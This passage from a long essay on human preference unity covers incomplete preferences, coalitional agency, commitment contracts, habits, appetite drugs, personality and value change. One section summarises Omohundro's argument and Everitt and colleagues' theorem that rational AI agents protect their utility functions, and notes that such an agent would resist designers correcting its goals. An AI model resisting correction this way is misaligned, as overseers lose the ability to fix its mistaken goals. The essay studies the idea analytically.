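In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen gives formal proofs for a similar rule. His agent chooses from the plans still acceptable to it, avoiding any that it previously ranked below another of them. Its preferences may have gaps but must not contain a cycle that includes a strict preference. Petersen proves that when such an agent knows what its choices will lead to, it never ends up with an outcome that it ranks below another it could have had. He extends the result to uncertain outcomes, first assuming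 that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The result holds without that assumption if the agent works backwards from its possible future choices.

Petersen's proofs refute the claim that avoiding waste requires complete preferences. Wentworth responded that the agent may still behave as if it had them, because once it picks a plan, it acts consistently with that plan. Petersen compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will stop, but it might have set off in the other direction, and it might do so tomorrow. He also shows that if the agent discovers choices it hadn't thought of, some gaps in its preferences may close in practice, but others always remain.

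Both are right, but over different timescales. A utility function fitted to the mule's walk would correctly predict its next few steps, which may be all we need, but it would be useless for predicting tomorrow's choice. To model a person over months, we need a utility function that stays the same from one plan to the next, and Petersen's agent is not guaranteed to have one.

Theorists disagree about what counts as a missed gain when preferences are incomplete and outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a friend tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes gets a bowling ticket and which gets a picnic ticket, then adds ten cents to the left one. The principle that Bales and colleagues defend permits taking the right envelope, because the dieter wouldn't prefer the contents of the left one however the coin landed. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues for a principle that favours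 the left envelope, which offers the same chance of each ticket plus ten cents. A set of utility functions of the kind Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok describe also favours the left, because every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. A veto committee would therefore choose the left envelope unanimously if it compared the gambles before opening the envelopes, but it might be split once it knew what was inside.

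### Could the parts of a human mind strike such a deal?

A person rarely knows which choices she will face, and forgets many she has made. The dieter can plan a week of meals, but she can't compare every sequence of snacks she might eat this year. She therefore can't rely on foresight to capture all the gains that Thornley and Petersen describe, and something like a contract could capture some of the rest.

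To agree on a contract, the parts would need similar expectations. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their method may fail if John and David disagree about which offers are likely. If David expected 20 mushroom evenings and 40 anchovy evenings, he would expect the same contract to lower his total from 140 to 120, and would refuse it. The experiments on dissociative identity disorder suggest that the parts of a human mind mostly share their information. But a person's expectations can still change with her state. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Among those who would receive it at a time of day when they were likely to be hungry, 78 percent chose an unhealthy snack if they were hungry when asked, compared with 56 percent if they had recently eaten. When the dieter makes a deal after dinner, she may misjudge how hungry she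 will be at four o'clock.

Bargaining is also difficult when each side can hide how much it wants something. John would get a better deal if he exaggerated his dislike of anchovy. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. This may matter less within a person, because there is little evidence that desires exaggerate their strength to gain an advantage. But if the parts are too simple to lie, they are probably also too simple to negotiate, and something else would have to make the deal for them, such as the person's own planning, gradual learning, or evolution.

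The comparison with a contract is weakest on enforcement. Whoever loses the coin toss would like to toss again, but John and David could hold each other to the result. If the dieter tosses a coin at breakfast to decide whether she may have biscuits that afternoon, nobody else can hold her to the result, because only she knows it. Personal rules and precommitment can help, but people often break their rules and can't always arrange to precommit.

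The human mind only partly meets the conditions for completing its preferences, and it probably meets them better for some choices than for others. When the same trade-off comes up every day, as between sleep and an extra hour of television, a person has many chances to notice that she keeps missing something better. Evolution may also have fixed some exchange rates, such as those between food and water, without any bargaining. Neither process has much chance to affect rare, momentous choices, like the one between two parents. Researchers could check this by repeating the sweetening test as people gain experience with a trade-off. If Wentworth and Lorell's argument describes people well, a small bonus should become decisive more often.

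### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggests that the parts of a mind may reach a lasting bargain without merging into a single maximiser. In *Coalitional agency*, he presents this as an alternative to the prediction that very intelligent AI systems will eventually pursue one simple goal, but he also uses himself as an example. He treats goals as subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, which must bargain with the others. Outside incentives can strengthen either side, but they don't determine the result.

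Part of the motivation is that goals depend on concepts that a person may later abandon. Ngo imagines a medieval believer who most wants his soul to reach heaven, and who later concludes that souls and heaven don't exist. If his utility function could never change, he would have to keep acting on increasingly strained hypotheticals in which he had been right. A coalition could instead replace the old goal with a related one, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. In Ngo's account, an early goal can also keep its influence long after the mind has outgrown it, because it gained a share of control when the mind was simpler. Ngo's own childhood goals still influence him in this way.

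Ngo also draws on arguments by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that a fair bargain may violate the independence axiom. Suppose the dieter has one free evening, and her desires for a run and for the sofa have equal weight and equal strength. A weighted sum makes her indifferent between running, staying in and tossing a coin to decide. It can never make her prefer the toss to both other options, because the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs. But two people with equal claims might prefer the toss because it gives each a chance. Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. It has some force for people, who can resent losing. It applies to desires only if ignoring one can be unfair, which is doubtful if the desire isn't an agent.

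Ngo acknowledges that the idea is speculative and that he doesn't know exactly what would make the bargains binding. He tentatively suggests self-trust. If a person breaks the commitments of her past self, she has less reason to expect that her future self will keep hers. This resembles Ainslie's account of personal rules and, like it, works only for someone who already expects to be fairly reliable. Ngo adds that a person who has since become more capable can usually keep old commitments without giving up much. That may be true of a promise to visit the sea every summer, but it is less true of a vow to become a concert pianist.

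*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) combines agents mathematically. It raises each agent's probabilities to a power that reflects that agent's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose one part of a person gives eating, working and resting probabilities of 60, 10 and 30 percent, and an equally weighted part gives them 10, 60 and 30 percent. The combined probabilities are about 31, 31 and 38 percent, so resting becomes the most likely outcome although neither part put it first. The paper defines a member of a group as benefiting when its expected welfare is at least as high under the combined probabilities as under its own. It proves that there can be groups in which every member benefits, but does not show that minds contain such groups.

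Ngo has since suggested that parts might bargain over how to make decisions instead of over the decisions themselves, since they can't foresee every choice. They could take turns, vote, or each control a different area of life. The dieter might let her concern for her health decide what she eats on weekdays and her love of biscuits decide on Saturdays. Most of the time, this would look just like a weighted sum that puts more weight on health from Monday to Friday. But suppose a friend offered her exceptionally good biscuits on a Tuesday. Under a weighted sum, she would eat them if they were good enough, whereas if her concern for her health decides on Tuesdays, she would save them for Saturday however good they were.

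## How do people change what they want, and how well does it work?

Someone whose desires conflict can look for a compromise between them, but she can also try to weaken one of them or keep it from affecting what she does. The dieter could change what she does, by walking home along a street with no shop. She could change what she desires, so that she passes the shop without wanting biscuits. Or she could change what she values, for example by coming to care less about her weight, so that eating a packet of biscuits would no longer be a lapse.

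People's desires and behaviour often don't change together. According to *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021), about 70 percent of smokers say they want to quit, but fewer than one in ten succeed each year. Many who do succeed still crave cigarettes for months, so their behaviour changes before their desires do.

### Paying to be held to a plan

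Precommitment works on behaviour, and a person may go on wanting the option she has ruled out as much as ever.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested a savings account they designed for a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients chose a date or an amount and could not withdraw their money until they reached it, except in emergencies such as a hospital stay. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so a client gained nothing from it except the restriction. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current or former clients, and the bank offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. 202 of those offered the account (28 percent) opened one.

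A year later, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in the control group. That was about 80 percent of their starting savings, but the estimate is imprecise and only just passes the loosest conventional test of significance. Bank staff had visited a third group to encourage saving in their existing accounts, and the average difference between that group and the offer group could easily be due to chance. The offer had a clearer effect on whether people saved more at all. Clients in the offer group were 10 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings than the control group, and about 6 points more likely than the encouragement group. Half of the new accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit of 100 pesos, so the gain probably came mostly from about a hundred people.

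Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed present bias were 16 percentage points more likely to open a locked account, as Laibson's model would predict if they knew about their bias. Among men the difference was small and not significant. But a locked account can also keep money away from a spouse or a cousin, and a woman who opens one for that reason may not be trying to restrain her later self.

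A contract to stop smoking is a more direct test, because it deals with the person's own temptation. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes one offered by the same bank. A smoker opened an account with at least 50 pesos, and for six months he could deposit money but not withdraw it. He then took a urine test for nicotine. If he passed, he got his money back without interest, and if he failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 signed. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months.

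Two thirds of the people who signed failed to quit. A smoker could pass the six-month test by abstaining for a few days, since he knew the date weeks ahead. The researchers therefore relied on a surprise test at 12 months, when nobody had money at stake. Smokers who received the offer were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on the assumptions made about people who were never tested. This is a large relative gain, because only about one in ten of the control group passed.

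The contract itself probably doesn't account for all of this. In the experiment's largest wave, 11.5 percent of those offered the contract passed the test at 12 months, compared with 8.5 percent of the control group, counting everyone who missed it as a smoker. But only 49 of the 515 people offered the contract in that wave signed it, and about nine of those 49 passed. Even if none of the nine would have quit otherwise, they account for less than two points of the three-point difference. The rest must be due to chance or to some effect of the offer on people who turned it down, which Giné and colleagues also raise as a possibility. They disclose that Karlan was president of a company that offers commitment contracts online.

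Effects on behaviour tend to fade when the incentive ends. *Physical activity after commitment lotteries* reports a trial in six company gyms, in which overweight employees who won a lottery could claim the prize only if they had met their attendance goal. One group had weekly lotteries for 13 weeks, and another also had a long-term lottery after 26 weeks. In the second half of the year, after the lotteries had ended, fewer people in the long-term group met the goal of two visits a week than before, but they still did better than the control group. The group with only weekly lotteries did no better than the control group.

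### Who asks to be tied down?

Economists often take a demand for commitment as a sign that people know they will be tempted. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) question this inference in *Who Chooses Commitment?*. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they visited at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never be larger, so it should appeal only to someone who wants to pressure her later self.

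| Visits required in four weeks | Members who chose the conditional $80 | Estimated average loss to those who chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 or more | 64% | $7.91 |
| 12 or more | 49% | $18.69 |
| 16 or more | 32% | $10.51 |

The researchers also offered members $80 for visiting *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 percent accepted. Carrera and colleagues report in the 2021 published version that about half of the people who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. Few people can need protection from exercising both too little and too much in the same month. The researchers found that members had not simply mixed up the contracts or stopped paying attention. They suggest that people judge the value of such unusual offers with a lot of random error, and some accept contracts they have no use for.

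Members also underestimated their bias towards immediate rewards. They behaved on average as if their β, the weight they gave to future rewards relative to immediate ones, was 0.55, but they expected it to be 0.84. A β of 0.55 implies a much stronger bias than the 0.89 that Augenblick and colleagues found for tedious work. Someone like this signs a contract because she expects to go to the gym, then stays at home and loses the $80. When the researchers showed members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tend to overestimate their future visits, demand for the contracts to exercise more fell. This suggests that the demand had come from overconfidence rather than self-knowledge, and that the information made people realise they would probably miss the target.

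The contracts did affect behaviour, since members randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition made 3.5 more visits. But the losses in the table, estimated from a model fitted to the members' choices, suggest that many members would have been better off without the contracts. The model also implies that paying everyone a fixed amount per visit would produce the same extra exercise more efficiently.

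Even so, some requests for commitment may be sound. *Conquering the inner couch potato* found that people who often precommitted in a task requiring effort also tended to do so in one requiring waiting, which suggests a stable preference. A model in which people try to maximise their motivation fitted their decisions better than one in which they guard against weak willpower. If the dieter says she would pay the shopkeeper to refuse her tomorrow, it would be worth asking whether she would also pay him to make her buy something. If she would do both, her first answer is poor evidence of a conflict between her evening self and her afternoon self.

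### Handing a choice over to a cue

Unlike a contract, which stops working when it expires, a habit can continue without further decisions. Suppose the dieter starts eating an apple at her desk each day as she packs her bag. At first she has to remember the apple and decide to eat it. Each repetition strengthens the link between packing up and eating, until packing her bag is enough to make her start eating the apple, and she may do it while thinking about something else.

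This link can persist even when people don't enjoy the result. In 2011, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave people at a cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much whether it was fresh or stale, although they didn't like the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, where the usual cues were missing, they ate less of the stale popcorn. A habit can therefore change what a person does without changing what she wants.

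Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, measured how long this takes. They asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose something healthy and do it once a day for 84 days after the same daily event, such as drinking a bottle of water with lunch. Each day, the volunteers also rated how automatic the behaviour felt, on a scale that ran from 0 to 42. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's ratings:

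automaticity on day x = a − b·e^(−cx)

Here a is the level at which the ratings stop rising, b is the difference between the starting level and that plateau, and c determines how quickly the rating approaches the plateau. With the median values (a = 35, b = 30 and c = 0.042), the rating rises from 5 to about 15 in the first ten days, but by less than one point between day 60 and day 70. Early repetitions therefore raise the rating more than later ones. Missing a single day lowered the rating by only about 0.3 points, and it recovered once the person resumed.

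The median time to reach 95 percent of the plateau was 66 days, and individual times ranged from 18 to 254. The longest times are extrapolations, since the study lasted only 84 days. More importantly, the curve fitted well for only 39 of the 82 people who provided enough data. Most of the others had performed the behaviour less regularly, and some showed no increase. *The Shape of Habits*, a plan to repeat the study at several centres, notes that the 66-day figure rests on those 39 people and that nobody had replicated it. The figure describes people for whom forming a habit went well, so it is a poor estimate for someone who is just starting.

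Other studies found similar medians and even more variation. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 experiments with 2,601 participants in total, but only four of the experiments reported how long habits took to form. In one of these, on healthy eating, the median was 59 days and the range was 4 to 335, but only 23 percent of participants reached the threshold for a habit. The reviewers judged 11 of the 20 experiments to be at high risk of bias. *What Makes a Habit?* (Bürgler, Milyavskaya and colleagues, 2026) followed 254 people for six months and found that some participants' habits became more automatic while others' became less so, depending partly on the behaviour.

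These results cover only part of the dieter's problem, because Singh and colleagues left out studies of people trying to stop an unhealthy behaviour. A new habit of eating apples doesn't erase an old habit of turning into the shop. Changing the setting may help more. In 2005, Wendy Wood and colleagues found that students who moved to a new university tended to keep old habits, such as exercising or watching television, when the setting stayed similar. When it changed, their behaviour depended more on what they intended to do. The dieter might find it easier to stop buying biscuits in the month her office moves.

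### Changing an appetite

Weaning a dieter off sugar is supposed to change the desire itself, by making biscuits taste too sweet. Paul Wise and colleagues tested something close to this in 2016. For three months, a small group of adults replaced 40 percent of their calories from simple sugars with other foods, while a comparison group ate as usual. By the third month, the low-sugar group rated puddings as about 40 percent sweeter than the comparison group did, but they didn't find sweet food any less pleasant. The dieter might therefore find biscuits sweeter and still like them just as much.

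Drugs can act on appetite more directly. Semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, imitates a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. In a 2017 study, John Blundell and colleagues gave it to 30 people with obesity for 12 weeks and compared the results with a period when the same people received a placebo. When they could eat as much as they liked, participants ate about a quarter less on the drug. They also reported less hunger and fewer cravings.

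The drug seems to affect more than eating. In a trial published in 2025, Christian Hendershot and colleagues gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder, who weren't seeking treatment, weekly injections of either low-dose semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Before and after treatment, participants visited a laboratory where they could drink alcohol. The semaglutide group drank less in the second session than the placebo group, and their weekly craving fell more, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Outside the laboratory, they had fewer drinks on the days they drank. However, the treatment didn't significantly affect how many days they drank or their average number of drinks per day over the whole period.

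The fall in craving makes this a better example of a changed desire than any contract or habit. Nobody had to persuade participants that drinking was bad for them, and most had not asked for help to stop. But 48 people and nine weeks are not enough to show how large the effect is or whether it lasts, and nausea, a common side effect, might have made alcohol less appealing. In 2022, Mette Klausen and colleagues reported a larger trial of a related drug, exenatide, in 127 patients. After 26 weeks, it had not reduced heavy drinking overall, although it seemed to help those with obesity.

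Using a drug in this way is also precommitment. Semaglutide has a half-life of about a week, so an injection on Sunday still affects the dieter's appetite when she passes the shop on Friday. She needs to make one good decision a week instead of one every afternoon. But the change doesn't outlast the treatment by much. In a 2022 follow-up by John Wilding and colleagues, people who stopped receiving both semaglutide and the diet and exercise advice that came with it had, within a year, regained two thirds of the weight they had lost.

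A drug taken to weaken one desire may also weaken others. In Hendershot's trial, the few participants who smoked also cut down on cigarettes more if they were taking semaglutide. Most smokers would welcome that, but a drug might also weaken desires that a person would prefer to keep.

### Choosing a different personality

The dieter may blame her lapses on a broader trait and wish she were more conscientious. In psychology, a trait is a lasting pattern in how someone thinks, feels and behaves, so changing one could change both what she does and what she wants.

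In 2015, Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley reported two 16-week experiments with 135 and 151 students. Students who said at the start that they wanted to be more extraverted, agreeable, conscientious or emotionally stable tended to report moving in that direction. In the first experiment, the researchers asked some students to write plans for changing, but the plans were vague and didn't help. In the second, they coached students to write specific plans, such as "if I feel stressed, then I will call my mum and talk about it", and these students changed somewhat more. But all the evidence came from the students' own reports, and students who want to be more outgoing may start to see themselves that way before anyone else does.

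Mirjam Stieger and colleagues dealt with this in an app trial published in 2021 by also asking participants' friends, relatives and partners. The researchers recruited 1,523 adults, who each chose one trait to increase or decrease. For three months, an app sent them small daily tasks, information and prompts to reflect on their progress.

| | Participants' own ratings | Ratings by people who knew them |
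| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted more of a trait | 0.52 standard deviations | 0.35 standard deviations |
| Wanted less of a trait | 0.58 standard deviations | 0.22 standard deviations, not significant |

Observers noticed about two thirds of the change that people reported when they wanted more of a trait, and less than half when they wanted less. This may be partly because many who wanted less of a trait chose neuroticism, and a friend can't easily see someone worrying less. The changes in both self-ratings and observer ratings were still present three months after the programme ended. However, the control group got the app after one month, so the trial has a randomised comparison for only the first month of the three-month programme and none for the follow-up.

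Wanting to change your personality does little unless you act on it. In 2019, Hudson and colleagues let 377 students choose weekly challenges, such as greeting a stranger, for 15 weeks. Students who completed more challenges changed more, but those who only accepted more did not. A 2024 review by Peter Haehner and colleagues found that a desire to change did little by itself, while structured programmes usually had some effect. In 2017, Brent Roberts and colleagues pooled 207 studies, mostly of clinical treatments such as psychotherapy, and found that personality traits changed by an average of 0.37 standard deviations over about six months, with emotional stability changing most.

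A change of a third or half a standard deviation is worthwhile but modest. If the dieter is more disorganised than 69 percent of people, half a standard deviation would bring her to the average. However, a questionnaire about conscientiousness doesn't measure whether she wants biscuits less or resists them more often.

### Values, and a theory of growing up

Few experiments have tried to change what people value. In 2014, Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv had students do a brief exercise in which they read about the importance of helping others and then wrote about why it mattered to them. In three experiments with 142 students in total, those who did the exercise came to rate kindness and helpfulness as more important than a control group did. In one experiment they were also more willing to volunteer, and in another the change in values lasted at least four weeks. But the students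 hadn't asked for this change, so the experiments don't show that people can deliberately change their own values.

The psychologist Robert Kegan makes a more ambitious claim, that adults can gain some control over desires and values that used to control them. In *The Evolving Self* (1982) and *In Over Our Heads* (1994), he describes development as a series of stages. At each stage, a person is "subject to" some things, meaning she sees the world through them and can't question them. Other things are "object", meaning she can examine them and decide what to do about them. For example, a small child is subject to her impulses, but an older child can hold an impulse back for the sake of a goal.

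Most adults, in Kegan's view, are at or between the following stages:

- **The socialised mind.** A person takes her standards from her relationships and her community. The dieter wants to be thin because the people around her admire thinness, and she feels their disapproval as her own failure.
- **The self-authoring mind.** She has her own standards and uses them to judge what others expect of her. She might keep dieting for her health and ignore her sister's remarks.
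- **The self-transforming mind.** She can also see her own standards as incomplete, and she is willing to learn from values that conflict with them.

Of Kegan's stages, the self-authoring mind is the closest to an agent with one set of aims, since a person at this stage weighs competing demands by her own standards. His final stage moves away from this in some respects. A person who reaches it no longer insists that her values form one complete system, and may treat an inner contradiction as something to learn from. So even if Kegan is right about how people develop, they don't end up with a single fixed utility function.

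Most of the evidence comes from long interviews about recent experiences, such as being angry or torn about something. Trained scorers judge from the answers what the person can and cannot question. Kegan estimated in 1994 that more than half of the adults in his samples had not fully reached the self-authoring stage and that almost none had passed well beyond it. These samples contained many highly educated Americans, so they can't be used to estimate how common the stages are in general.

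Studies that follow the same people over time are more useful, but they are few and small. In a 2007 study by Paul Bartone and colleagues, about half of 38 cadets at the US military academy at West Point moved to a higher level between their first and final years. Cadets at higher levels also received better leadership ratings. This fits Kegan's theory, but the study had no comparison group, and four years of higher education might simply teach people to talk about themselves in more complex ways.

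The evidence for a link to inner unity is weaker still. The interview measures how people explain their experiences, not whether they keep their plans or want conflicting things less often. The dieter could give a subtle account of where her ideal of thinness came from and still buy biscuits that afternoon. These studies also don't show that people can choose to move up a stage. Kegan's account is a plausible description of how some adults come to question inherited standards, but there is very little evidence that it works as a method for becoming a more unified agent.

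### Why people change only in part

To change a desire on purpose, a person needs some idea of what is causing her behaviour, and people are often wrong about this. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the pair on the far left, but when asked for their reasons, none mentioned position. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. People missed most of the switches, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

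Neither experiment involved anything that mattered much to the participants, and people may understand a long struggle with smoking or food better than a quick choice between stockings. But someone who mistakes the cause of a habit may try the wrong remedy. If the dieter buys biscuits because she dreads an empty flat, a drug that reduces hunger might only lead her to buy something else at the same shop.

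Motives also return, sometimes because the body restores them. Priya Sumithran and colleagues reported in 2011 on 50 overweight people who followed a strict diet for ten weeks. Those who completed it lost about 13.5 kilograms on average. Several of their appetite hormones shifted toward levels that encourage eating, and they felt hungrier, so dieting had strengthened the desire that competed with it. A year later, after they had regained some of the weight, these changes persisted.

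The hardest limit is that a person has to use her existing motives to change them. The smokers who signed the contract in the Philippines were already more hopeful about quitting than those who declined it. Before hearing about the contract, 74 percent had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48 percent of the others. Those who signed still had to keep making an effort. The ones who later failed made an average of seven deposits, while those who passed made 21. Lally and colleagues point out that forming a habit also takes self-control until the behaviour becomes automatic. The people who most need a new habit may therefore be the least able to repeat the behaviour enough to form it.

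Outside help can reduce this dependence. Weekly visits from a bank employee make it easier to deposit money, and 12 percent of smokers signed when the contract included such visits, compared with 4 percent when it didn't. A weight-loss drug works whether or not the dieter feels determined that day. But someone still has to arrange the visits or take the next injection, and the motives for doing so may also weaken.

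People can't set aside all their motives while they change them. A dieter can ask whether she should want to be thin, but to answer she has to rely on something else she cares about, such as her health or how she wants to spend her evenings. Those concerns may have come from the same magazines and school friends as her wish to be thin, and it is a separate question whether they can give her a good reason to adopt new values.

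## Can a person have good reason to adopt new values?

A student who needs one more credit to graduate signs up for a course on classical music because it fits her timetable. She finds concerts dull and would rather spend her Saturday evenings with friends. A year later she loves Schubert and goes to a concert every Saturday.

She had a good reason to earn the credit, but it is much less clear that she had a good reason to become a music lover. People judge a choice by the values they have when they make it, and at the time she cared far less about concerts than about her friends. If one of her existing values favoured the change, she was only pursuing what she already cared about. If none did, the change may have been lucky, but she had no reason to want it. Her later love of music can't have been her reason, since she didn't have it yet.

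### Why a maximiser would refuse

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from change. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them. It would then work against its original goal. An agent that foresees this will want its later self to keep its current goals.

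The argument applies to people as well as machines. Suppose someone offers a peaceful person a pill that would make her want to kill. She would refuse it even if she expected to be perfectly content as a killer, because she cares now about the people she would kill.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a theorem. In its model, an action consists of what the agent does in the world and which utility function it will have next. The paper compares three kinds of agent, which differ in how they predict and score the future. Suppose the peaceful person scores a day 5 if she kills nobody and 0 if she kills. After taking the pill, she would kill every day and score each day 10.

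| Kind of agent | What she expects to do after the pill | Function she scores it by | A day with the pill | A day without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | Kill | The new one | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | Stay peaceful | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Kill | The present one | 0 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent takes the pill. It would do better still to adopt a function that gives every outcome the highest possible score, like a chess program that finds a way to set its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. The ignorant agent doesn't care either way, so it may ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent refuses. It values an action as

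E[u(what happens next) + γ · V(what follows)]

where u and V both use its present utility function, and γ is the discount factor. The later self's function matters only for predicting what the later self will do. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, it will make only changes that leave its actions optimal by its original function. It may still make harmless changes, such as running faster. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, which the newer theorem does not need.

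The student would have to refuse too. Suppose she now values an evening with friends at 6 and a concert at 2, and the course would raise the concert to 9. She would then spend her Saturdays at concerts and, by her present values, lose 4 each time. If the course credit is worth 30 to her, the losses would exceed it after eight weeks. A realistic maximiser who foresaw this would drop the course, or find a way to take it without letting it change her tastes.

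### What the argument assumes

The student must already have one utility function that covers the choice. If she has never decided how concerts compare with evenings out, coming to love music could add a preference without changing any she already has.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that an agent's utility doesn't depend on which utility function it has, and that the world doesn't respond when the function changes. Omohundro's exceptions to the rule mostly break one of these assumptions. An agent that wanted its own utility function to be zero would have to change it. An agent that came to value revenge for its own sake, and let others know, could deter attacks that a calculating agent could not. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that criminal systems might accept law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment. In each case, the agent's old values give it good reason to adopt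 new ones. People are often in this position, because others can tell, at least roughly, what they care about. Someone who wants friends has a reason to start caring about people for their own sake, since few of us want a friend who is always calculating.

The agent must also know what the change will do to it, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. People rarely know this. One reason the student didn't refuse the course is that she had no idea it would change her.

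The theorem shows what serves a person's present values, but it doesn't show that those values deserve protection. Everitt and colleagues point out that if an agent's utility function changes as it learns what is valuable, a realistic agent will want to stop learning. It would also resist designers who tried to correct a mistake in its goals. This would be a serious defect in a person who suspects that her values are narrow, because she may reasonably want to know whether they are any good.

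### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Frankfurt distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, to understand them, without wanting to take the drug. A person has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to move her to act, and he thought having such volitions was essential to being a person.

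A maximiser with higher-order preferences can accept new values, because she can care which utility function she has. If the student badly wanted to be someone who loves music, that could outweigh the lost Saturdays. But this wish would be one of her existing values, so we would still need to explain how she could have a reason to adopt it.

It is also unclear why a higher-order desire should have more authority. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that it is just another desire. The dieter wants biscuits and wants not to want them, but she may also wish that she minded her appetite less. If she needs a third desire to settle the conflict between the first two, she may need a fourth to support the third, and so on. Frankfurt later compared a person who commits herself to a desire with someone who stops checking a sum because she is confident of the answer. This plausibly describes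 how people stop, but it doesn't explain why the dieter should stop at disapproving of her appetite rather than at wishing she minded it less.

Higher-order preferences can also change along with first-order ones. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. He eventually had a child, became boring too, and was happy. He had not wanted to acquire his new preferences, but he approved of them once he had them. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes that economists use data on such second-order preferences to refine their rankings of what is good for people, since the data reveal what people identify with. For this man, the ranking would depend on whether the economist interviewed him before or after the birth.

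The music student had no wish to love music when she enrolled, so Frankfurt's account doesn't apply to her at that point. It might apply later, if she began to want the music to matter to her and kept going to concerts for that reason.

### Acting on a value one doesn't yet grasp

In Conversations with Tyler's *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard asks how people get themselves to care about things they don't yet care about. Her main example is a student in a music appreciation class. The student has to work to stay awake, according to *Aspiration*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of Callard's book of the same name.

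Callard's student can't explain her effort by the value of music, because she doesn't yet see that value. She may promise herself chocolate for staying awake, but she knows that chocolate is a poor reason for listening to a symphony. Callard calls her reason "proleptic", meaning that it stands in for a better reason she hopes to have later. She wouldn't switch to an easier class that offered the same chocolate, because the chocolate matters only as a help towards hearing what others hear in the music.

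Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, contrasts this process, which she calls aspiration, with self-cultivation. A self-cultivator acquires skills, habits or desires that serve values she already has, and so becomes a more coherent version of herself, whereas an aspirant acquires new values through her own work. Callard argues against the view that every change of values must be either self-cultivation or something that happens to a person.

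A defender of the single utility function could reply that the aspirant is a self-cultivator after all. Perhaps she already values whatever is worth hearing, doubts her own ear, and takes the class to find out what she is missing. She would then only be gathering information, which a maximiser can do without changing her utility function. This reply works well when she already knows how to recognise what she is looking for, but less well for music, because part of what the class teaches her is how to tell a good performance from a dull one, and she can't gather the evidence until she has begun to learn this.

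Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, accepts that Callard has found a real phenomenon but objects that the aspirants in Callard's examples have only intellectual respect for what they pursue, and no desire for it. Most people who take up music already enjoy a few tunes and want more, and that enjoyment is an ordinary reason to continue. This makes the start of the process less mysterious. But enjoying a few tunes is a reason to listen to them, and does not by itself explain why someone would reorganise her week around music.

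The student who enrols for credit isn't an aspirant, since she would happily switch to an easier course. Suppose that in the fifth week a slow movement catches her attention, and she plays it again at home to find out what she heard. Callard's account fits her from then on and explains why she does more than the credit requires, but it doesn't fit the earlier weeks, when she was changing mostly without trying to.

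A value that someone only partly understands can also be a bad one. A recruit to a violent gang may find its code of honour baffling at first and gradually come to see the point of it. Callard's account helps us understand why the recruit would try to learn the code's value, but the recruit still needs some other way to tell whether that value is worth having.

### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

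Sometimes a person can't even roughly foresee what it would be like to have the new values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes two ways an experience can change someone. The experience transforms her epistemically if she can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally if it changes her core preferences, her goals or how she lives.

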